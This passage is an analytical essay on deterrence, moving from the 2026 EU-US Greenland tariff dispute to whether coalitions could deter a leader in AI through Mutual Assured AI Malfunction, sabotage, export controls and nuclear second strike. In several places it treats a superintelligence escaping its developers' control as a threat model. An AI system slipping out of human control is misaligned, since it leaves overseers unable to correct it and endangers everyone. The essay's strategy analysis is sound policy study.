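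The EU had two threats available. The first was a set of counter-tariffs on American exports worth 93 billion euros a year. The EU had prepared them in 2025 and suspended them until early February 2026, when they would take effect unless it extended the suspension. This worked much like an automatic rule, since governments that wanted to avoid retaliation had to act to stop it. The second was the Anti-Coercion Instrument, which the EU had never used. Macron wanted to activate it, while the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, was more cautious and wanted to avoid escalation. Even if activated, the instrument could not have produced any measures by 1 February.

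On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump said he would not use force. Hours later, after meeting NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, he dropped the tariffs and announced the framework of a future deal on Greenland. The EU then left its counter-tariffs suspended.

The European threat may have contributed to this result. It was specific, it was due to take effect within days of the American tariffs, and it would have hit roughly a quarter of American goods exports to the EU. Greenland is also part of a member state's territory, so it mattered more to Europeans than an ordinary trade dispute. That made their threat to retaliate more credible.

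But there are strong rival explanations. American share prices fell by about 2 per cent on 20 January, and government bonds also fell. This might have been enough, because Trump had suspended many of his tariffs in April 2025 after a similar fall in the bond market, before the EU had imposed any counter-tariffs. Several Republican senators opposed any attempt to take Greenland by pressure, and Rutte's framework gave Trump something to present as a success. The EU's threat was also less convincing because in July 2025 it had accepted a 15 per cent American tariff on most of its exports without using the same list of counter-tariffs.

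The market explanation and the European one can both be partly true. Investors sold partly because they feared a trade war, which would happen only if Europe retaliated. The European threat may therefore have influenced Trump through share prices, much as Pakistan's nuclear threat may have influenced India through Washington. No published record shows which consideration was decisive, and their effects cannot be separated in a single dispute where everything happened within a week.

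The deterrent effect of the soldiers in Greenland is even harder to assess. A few dozen Europeans could not have stopped an American landing, but the United States would have had to capture or shoot allied troops to carry one out. That prospect could have deterred Trump only if he was seriously considering force, and nobody outside his administration knows whether he was.

The coalition held together. The eight governments issued a joint statement on 18 January, and none of them abandoned Denmark to save its own exports. That week Trump also put pressure on France alone, threatening a 200 per cent tariff on its wine and champagne because Macron would not join his Board of Peace, a body he had set up to oversee Gaza. But Trump withdrew the tariffs on the eight only four days after announcing them, before any company had paid anything. It is much less certain that the eight would have stayed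 united through months of American tariffs.

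## Could a weaker coalition deter the leader in artificial intelligence?

The eight governments in the Greenland dispute were resisting tariffs. A coalition trying to keep another country from dominating the world through artificial intelligence (AI) would have more to lose. Its opponent would be a capability leader, meaning a party ahead of every rival in a decisive capability, and would have far more to gain. No coalition has yet tested a deterrent threat against such a leader, so the evidence consists of arguments, analogies and a few tabletop exercises.

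Most of the argument concerns superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that would far surpass people at almost every mental task. Nobody knows whether it would let one country dominate the others. But deterrence depends on what the leader believes, and a government that expects superintelligence to bring permanent dominance will place a very high value on building it.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

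In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. The paper argues that great powers would sabotage a rival's attempt to build a superintelligence before it was finished, because the rival could use the system to subjugate everyone else or lose control of it, in which case the system itself might threaten everyone. Since each great power could do this to the others, none would dare to make an open bid for dominance. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction.

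In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) propose that the main trigger for action by rivals be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors. They define this as fully autonomous AI research, not research in which AI only assists people. Rivals would begin with covert interference and move towards open attacks if the project continued, which would give the leader several chances to stop.

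Hendrycks and Khoja expect the threat to work because advanced AI projects are easy to disrupt. They need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, housed in data centres that are too large and hot to put underground easily. Security at most AI companies is lax, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile. A leader could fix these weaknesses, but doing so would take time and money away from the race.

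MAIM is mostly deterrence by denial, because sabotage would stop the leader from getting what it wanted, much as the Swiss threatened to do by blowing up their railway tunnels. French missiles, by contrast, would have destroyed Soviet cities but left the Soviet army in France. Sabotage would also come before the leader had won, so a government would be acting to save itself while it still could, and Aron's doubt about suicide applies less strongly. But the possible responses also include attacks on things unrelated to AI, which *Refining MAIM* (2025) classes as punishment. The essay is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that wants to halt the most advanced AI development.

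The three authors were thinking of rival great powers, above all the United States and China. In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, MAIM's proponents described it as a way to "maintain strategic advantage" and restrict rivals' ambitions. Among these rivals, Russia may come closest to being a weak state that could deter a strong one. Delaney suggests in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* that Russia has more reason than China to sabotage the leader, because it has no other way to compete in AI.

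### Why a very large prize calls for denial

Suppose the leader values dominance through AI at 5,000 units and the worst damage its opponents can do is 1,000. Even if retaliation were certain, the leader would expect to come out 4,000 ahead.

Denial reduces the leader's chance of winning the prize. If nobody interferes, the project might have a 90 per cent chance of success, for an expected gain of 4,500. If sabotage cuts the chance to 1 per cent, the expected gain falls to 50. A loss of 60 would then deter the leader, whether from wasted investment, sanctions or a 6 per cent chance of the worst damage.

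However, the sabotage has to be extremely effective. If the leader still has a 20 per cent chance of success, its expected gain is 1,000, which equals the expected loss from certain retaliation. According to MIRI's essay, sabotage probably cannot do more than cause delay, since developers can go back to an earlier version of a model and start again. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached. The essay also describes tabletop exercises in which the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but stopped neither. These were only a few games, but they are the closest thing to a test of MAIM.

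Delaying the leader is much less useful than defeating it, because the leader can try again. If each year's attempt has a 20 per cent chance of success despite the sabotage, the leader has a 67 per cent chance of succeeding within five years. With a 1 per cent chance a year, the figure is about 5 per cent. The saboteurs would have to keep the chance that low while the leader learned from every attack, as Israel learned from Hezbollah's barrages.

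Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM only has to hold for some years, until governments can set up an arrangement they can verify, and does not have to prevent superintelligence for ever. They add that the threat would help even against a leader determined to continue, because that leader would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable defence of sabotage as a way to gain time, but in making it they concede that the threat might not deter the leader.

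Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation also found that a state may have little to lose by carrying on with its AI programme, since it loses the programme whether it halts or other countries sabotage it. The threat therefore works better if a leader that stops can keep something valuable. Suppose its ordinary AI industry is worth 400 units and sabotage would destroy a quarter of it. Carrying on now brings an expected loss of 100, which outweighs the expected gain of 50. This works only if the saboteurs are willing to leave ordinary AI alone as long as the leader does not cross the line.

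The leader would also be easier to deter if it feared its own project. RAND researchers have modelled the race as a choice in which each side weighs the perceived benefits of being first against the perceived risks. If American leaders thought a successful project had a 30 per cent chance of escaping their control, at a loss of 10,000 units, they would value success at 500 units instead of 5,000. A threat of 1,000 units of damage would then deter them if they thought it more than 50 per cent likely to be carried out. If they put the chance of losing control at 35 per cent, they would expect to lose by succeeding, and no threat would be needed. Convincing a leader that its project is dangerous could therefore deter it more than a large increase in the threatened damage, although the leader would have good reason to suspect the motives of a rival that tried.

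### Can outsiders see the line?

A coalition can enforce a line only if it can tell when the leader has crossed it. A Soviet invasion of France would have been obvious, but a foreign government might not notice that a company had automated its research. As MIRI points out in its essay, AI tools also speed up AI research a little more with each generation, so a leader could cross the line in steps too small to justify an attack. Spies would know even less about a new model's abilities than its developers, who often cannot predict them and can increase them considerably after the main training.

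Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which leaves time to react. They also argue that deterrence does not need precise lines. American generals have suggested, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has shut down the American power grid. This is weak evidence that the threat worked, since perhaps no rival wanted to attack the grid. The comparison is also imperfect because a vague line can still deter an act that everyone would see, such as a grid attack, but is much more dangerous when the act may be invisible, as a recursion may be.

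In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Jason Ross Arnold warns that a government could miss a real advance, or could mistake normal activity for a bid for dominance and attack without cause. False alarms could easily outnumber true ones. Suppose that 5 per cent of large AI projects are real bids for dominance, and that intelligence agencies raise the alarm for 80 per cent of those and for 20 per cent of the harmless ones. Out of 100 projects, they would raise 4 true alarms and 19 false ones, so a government that attacked at every alarm would be wrong more than four times out of five.

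Inspections would help, and under MAIM the threat of sabotage is meant to persuade states to accept them. MIRI's essay calls this circular, because the states making the threat would need inspections to know when to carry it out. A coalition could avoid this problem by threatening something else the leader values until it let inspectors in. But that would be compellence, and Iran's use of it in the Strait of Hormuz has shown how long a stronger power can hold out.

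The essay recommends drawing the line much earlier, at manufacturing advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Both are far easier to see than a change in how researchers work. But a line there would deprive the leader of many of the ordinary benefits of AI, which makes restraint less attractive.

Barnett and Scher (2025) argue in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that a balance based on sabotage would be stable only as long as states could see into one another's projects and disrupt them. Security would have to keep out terrorists while still letting in foreign governments. An American president seems unlikely to tell a company to leave its most valuable secrets within China's reach. Delaney lists limiting security in this way among the policies that would make MAIM safer, along with building data centres in remote places where an attack would kill fewer people.

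### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rehman and his colleagues also doubted that the threat was credible. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, his co-author Mazarr summarises their argument that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, stress how exposed the data centres are. The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of attack. Covert interference is a fairly credible threat, because governments already do similar things to one another, but it may not stop a project. An attack large enough to stop one would probably start a war between nuclear powers.

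Covert interference helps the saboteur avoid retaliation, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Hendrycks and Khoja say that this does not weaken MAIM as a deterrent. They are right about deterrence by denial, because a leader who expects his project to fail has reason not to start it, no matter who would sabotage it. But he also needs to know what he did to provoke the sabotage. If he thinks it was an accident or the work of criminals, he will repair the damage and carry on.

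Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives a probability for each. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would use sabotage to delay American development by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying the three gives about a 25 per cent chance that all the claims hold.

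These are one analyst's guesses. He assumes that the claims are largely independent, though he notes that China's willingness to act depends on how it expects Washington to respond. The result is still useful as an estimate by someone who takes the idea seriously. The estimate is for China, a great power with a large nuclear arsenal and its own AI industry, so the chance is presumably lower for a group of weaker countries. A six-month delay would also fall far short of cutting the leader's chance of success to 1 per cent.

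Defenders of MAIM answer that governments' ideas about what is acceptable can change quickly. Mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. But Mazarr observed that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking in these terms when he wrote. American officials assumed they were ahead and would stay ahead, and Chinese experts mostly expected a gradual competition in which using AI mattered as much as having the best model.

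### The closing window

A weak state can spend decades preparing for an invasion, but it may have only a short time to stop an AI project. According to *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, this is because once AI has automated most AI research, the country with the best AI also improves it fastest, so its lead can only grow.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubted that one country could get so far ahead, since the United States and China were probably only months apart in 2025. But a lead of months could put the leader's AI far ahead in capability if research suddenly accelerated. If the leader is six months ahead when it automates its research, and research then goes ten times faster, it will have done the equivalent of five years' work at the old pace by the time the follower automates too. If automation only doubles the speed, the gap is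 one year's work.

The leader's progress could also remove its rivals' means of stopping it. Mazarr and his colleagues pointed out that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to block the attack. Even before then, the leader might use better AI to find the weaknesses in its computer systems that saboteurs had been relying on.

If weaker states expect this, they have a reason to attack early. For example, a state might see a 40 per cent chance that the leader will use its AI to dominate it, which would be a loss of 2,000 units. Sabotage today would have a 60 per cent chance of stopping the project but would bring a loss of 300 from reprisals. Attacking at once therefore has an expected loss of 620, made up of 300 for the reprisals and 320 for the chance that sabotage fails and domination follows. The state could instead wait a year to learn what the leader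 intends and attack only if it has to. Waiting has an expected loss of 440 if sabotage would still work 60 per cent of the time, but 760 if the leader's defences would by then have cut that chance to 20 per cent. In the second case, the state does better to attack immediately, even though it thinks the leader is probably harmless.

China's nuclear programme in 1969 and North Korea's in 2017 also created a temptation to strike early, but in those cases it was the stronger side that thought it was running out of time. Rehman and his colleagues feared that MAIM would lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other's research in near paranoia. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, also expects the race to intensify as the technology gets closer.

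Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself. A state with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work, even if MAIM had never been proposed. They want to reduce the danger through regular talks, agreed steps of escalation and an understanding that nobody will suddenly fortify their data centres. They are right that a government might attack without such a doctrine, but an announced threat of sabotage also gives the leader a reason to hide its work and harden its data centres, and both would leave rivals less time to act.

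Mazarr doubts there will be a single moment when one country could disarm the rest, because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, at different times in different fields, with years between a discovery and any military use of it. If he is right, nobody would need to strike first. But this would keep the peace only if leaders believed it, and he accepts that one side might act on a false belief that the change will be sudden.

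### Would the leader be safe if it stopped?

American leaders who gave up a project under threat of Chinese sabotage would want to know that China had stopped too and would not overtake them. Delaney thinks China might agree to stop, because a government frightened enough to attack American data centres would probably accept limits on its own. Without reliable inspection, each side would still be tempted to continue in secret.

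Suppose American leaders see a 50 per cent chance that China will win the race if they stop, and would count that as a loss of 3,000 units. Success would then also spare them an expected loss of 1,500, raising its value from 5,000 to 6,500. If sabotage leaves them a 1 per cent chance of success, their expected gain rises only from 50 to 65, because a project that is almost sure to fail offers little protection against China. But if sabotage leaves them a 20 per cent chance, the expected gain rises from 1,000 to 1,300, and even certain retaliation worth 1,000 is no longer enough to deter them. Assurance therefore matters most when denial is imperfect, which is more likely.

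Mazarr would drop the threat and begin with assurance. He proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, watch each other closely, keep investing so that neither falls far behind, and make their societies more resistant to attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also argues for resilience instead of an all-out race. Mazarr would also hide, disperse and defend American AI facilities so that nobody can disable them, which would remove the vulnerability that MAIM depends on. Either MAIM or Mazarr's plan could reduce the risk of war, but a country cannot both protect its data centres and leave them vulnerable. Mazarr's plan also suits the United States and China much better than countries that have no hope of keeping up.

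### What middle powers could threaten

Countries such as Germany, Japan and Brazil have large economies but little prospect of winning a race to superintelligence. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls their most likely course a "Vassal's Wager", in which they ally with a superpower and hope it will respect their sovereignty after it wins. In 2025 the group behind that study proposed instead that middle powers agree to jointly deter anyone, including the superpowers, from developing superintelligence.

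The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both the world's population and its economic output. By rough current figures, the European Union and India would be enough. Members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement and stop importing AI services from them. If an outsider's research became more dangerous, members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim the right to defend themselves. Each step would have a published trigger, and all members would act simultaneously. This automatic rule is meant to prevent a volunteer's dilemma, in which each member waits for another to act, and the leader would have to spread its reprisals over all the members.

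Export controls would probably be the members' best tool if the right countries joined. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines needed to print the most advanced chips, and factories in Taiwan and South Korea make most of those chips and much of the memory used with them. Withholding these is a form of denial that requires no attack. But an embargo would not affect the chips the leader already has, which will keep working for years. It would slow a leader that still needed several generations of hardware, but might do almost nothing to one that was a year from success.

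The other economic penalties work by punishment, so whether they deter depends on how much the leader expects to gain. Suppose complete isolation would do the leader 300 units of damage and winning is worth 5,000. Isolation deters a leader who sees a 5 per cent chance of winning, since the expected gain is only 250. At a 50 per cent chance, the expected gain is 2,500 and the same isolation no longer deters. The proposal therefore calls for the coalition to form early, while diplomatic and economic pressure might be enough, because leaders who believe that total victory is close will put up with enormous temporary losses. But governments are least likely to make sacrifices while superintelligence still seems remote.

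A leader could also deal with members separately, offering one cheap access to its best AI and threatening to withdraw military protection from another. The proposal's first version did not address this, and its defenders have since suggested heavy penalties for leaving the coalition. They put more faith in conviction, arguing that a government will be hard to bribe if it expects superintelligence to destroy its country or its independence. That may be true, but few governments have shown that they expect this, and many middle powers depend on the United States for their defence.

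The coalition's best chance may lie in the rivalry between the two superpowers. If either joined, the other would face both its main rival and most of its trading partners. Each could therefore do serious harm to the other by joining first. The hope behind the proposal is that this would eventually lead both to stop racing and hurry to sign. However, the superpower left outside could see its rival's joining as an attempt to encircle it.

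Claiming a right to self-defence would not give the coalition's members the means to exercise it. Most middle powers could not attack a well-defended site in the United States or China, and those that could do some damage would face ruinous reprisals. MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, provides for sanctions first, then recognises a right to carry out narrow cyber and military operations against facilities that are developing superintelligence. Such a clause could make enforcement look more legitimate, but against a nuclear-armed leader it would be credible only if another great power backed it.

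Forethought, a research organisation, has suggested that middle powers bargain for leverage in advance. One idea is to put American data centres where they would be easy to attack, even in space, so that the United States could not quietly break its promises later. This would also extend the period in which weaker states could deter it. But the United States would have to agree to this when it was already stronger, and the weaker states would have to offer it something worth the risk.

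Other advice to middle powers does not involve deterrence. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends "sovereign AI", the ability to influence, develop and use the technology in line with national interests. Liu (2026), in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, thinks full independence is unachievable and prefers small partnerships between countries with different strengths. Neither approach would stop a leader from continuing to develop AI. They might give middle powers more bargaining power, and they are much less risky than confronting the United States or China.

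### Would nuclear weapons still protect the weak?

Some weaker powers already have nuclear missiles that could inflict unacceptable damage on an AI leader. These missiles could keep the leader from using its AI to conquer them, which would reduce the value of winning the race. But these powers would be very unlikely to fire them just because a foreign company had trained a new model. According to LawAI, a legal research institute, the winner will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence survives. If deterrence does not survive, countries will take great risks to preserve their ability to retaliate, no matter who wins.

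Suppose a leader would gain 5,000 units if it could disarm every opponent, but only 500, mostly through trade and influence, if it still had to fear nuclear retaliation. If a weaker country can do 1,000 units of damage, the chance of retaliation would have to exceed 50 per cent to deter the leader from pursuing the smaller gain. Nobody would believe that nuclear war over lost markets was that likely, so the weaker country would still have to live with the leader's economic power, though its missiles could protect its territory and government.

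Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, examined in *Foreign Affairs* whether AI would end this protection. In an interview (Rodriguez 2026, *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence*), they say it probably won't. AI can search data much faster than people can, but it cannot make seawater transparent, and the defender can respond with decoys and other countermeasures.

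Sanchez reached a similar conclusion about missile submarines in *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*. He looked at quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics, and found a real but incremental improvement only in AI-assisted processing of passive sonar, which listens for the sounds a submarine makes. He saw no meaningful near-term threat to submarine forces that can now survive an attack.

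*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* explains that an attacker who found the weapons would also have to destroy them all at once, before anyone could order retaliation. Without knowing exactly where a submarine was, the attacker would have to use many warheads to cover a large area of ocean, and China has only about 600 in total. Disabling the weapons or the command system from a distance would be no easier. Delaney notes that states can isolate nuclear command systems from outside networks, and expects that an attempt to block every launch would leave perhaps dozens of warheads usable.

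AI could even make weapons harder to find. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* describes Edward Geist's argument that AI may act as a "fog of war machine", helping defenders deceive the enemy more than it helps attackers see. This would favour a weak state, which needs to keep only a few weapons hidden.

Pimpale (2026) takes the opposite view in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, warning that a large enough lead in AI could make a disarming first strike possible. A paper published by OpenAI illustrates how this might happen with a scenario in which AI has made research on undersea sensing ten times faster by 2030. Ten years of work would then produce as much progress as a century at the old rate. By the time the last of twelve planned American Columbia-class submarines first went to sea, sensors would be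 fifty years ahead of what its designers had expected it to face at the end of its life.

The tenfold speed is an assumption, and faster research would also improve the methods of hiding submarines. The paper does not contradict Sanchez, who was judging technologies that exist or are in sight. His evidence is much better for the next several years, but it applies less to a leader whose AI can do decades of research in the time its opponents take to build their next submarine. Supporters of MAIM fear exactly that kind of leader.

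Small nuclear powers would be the first to lose their protection. Suppose a new sensor gave the leader a 90 per cent chance of finding any given submarine on patrol, independently of the others. The leader would have an 81 per cent chance of finding both submarines of a navy with two on patrol, but only a 35 per cent chance of finding all ten of a larger navy's. Forethought advises middle powers to keep their ability to strike back, which for Britain and France could mean each having more than one submarine at sea. They would have to order the extra submarines long before they knew whether the sensor was possible.
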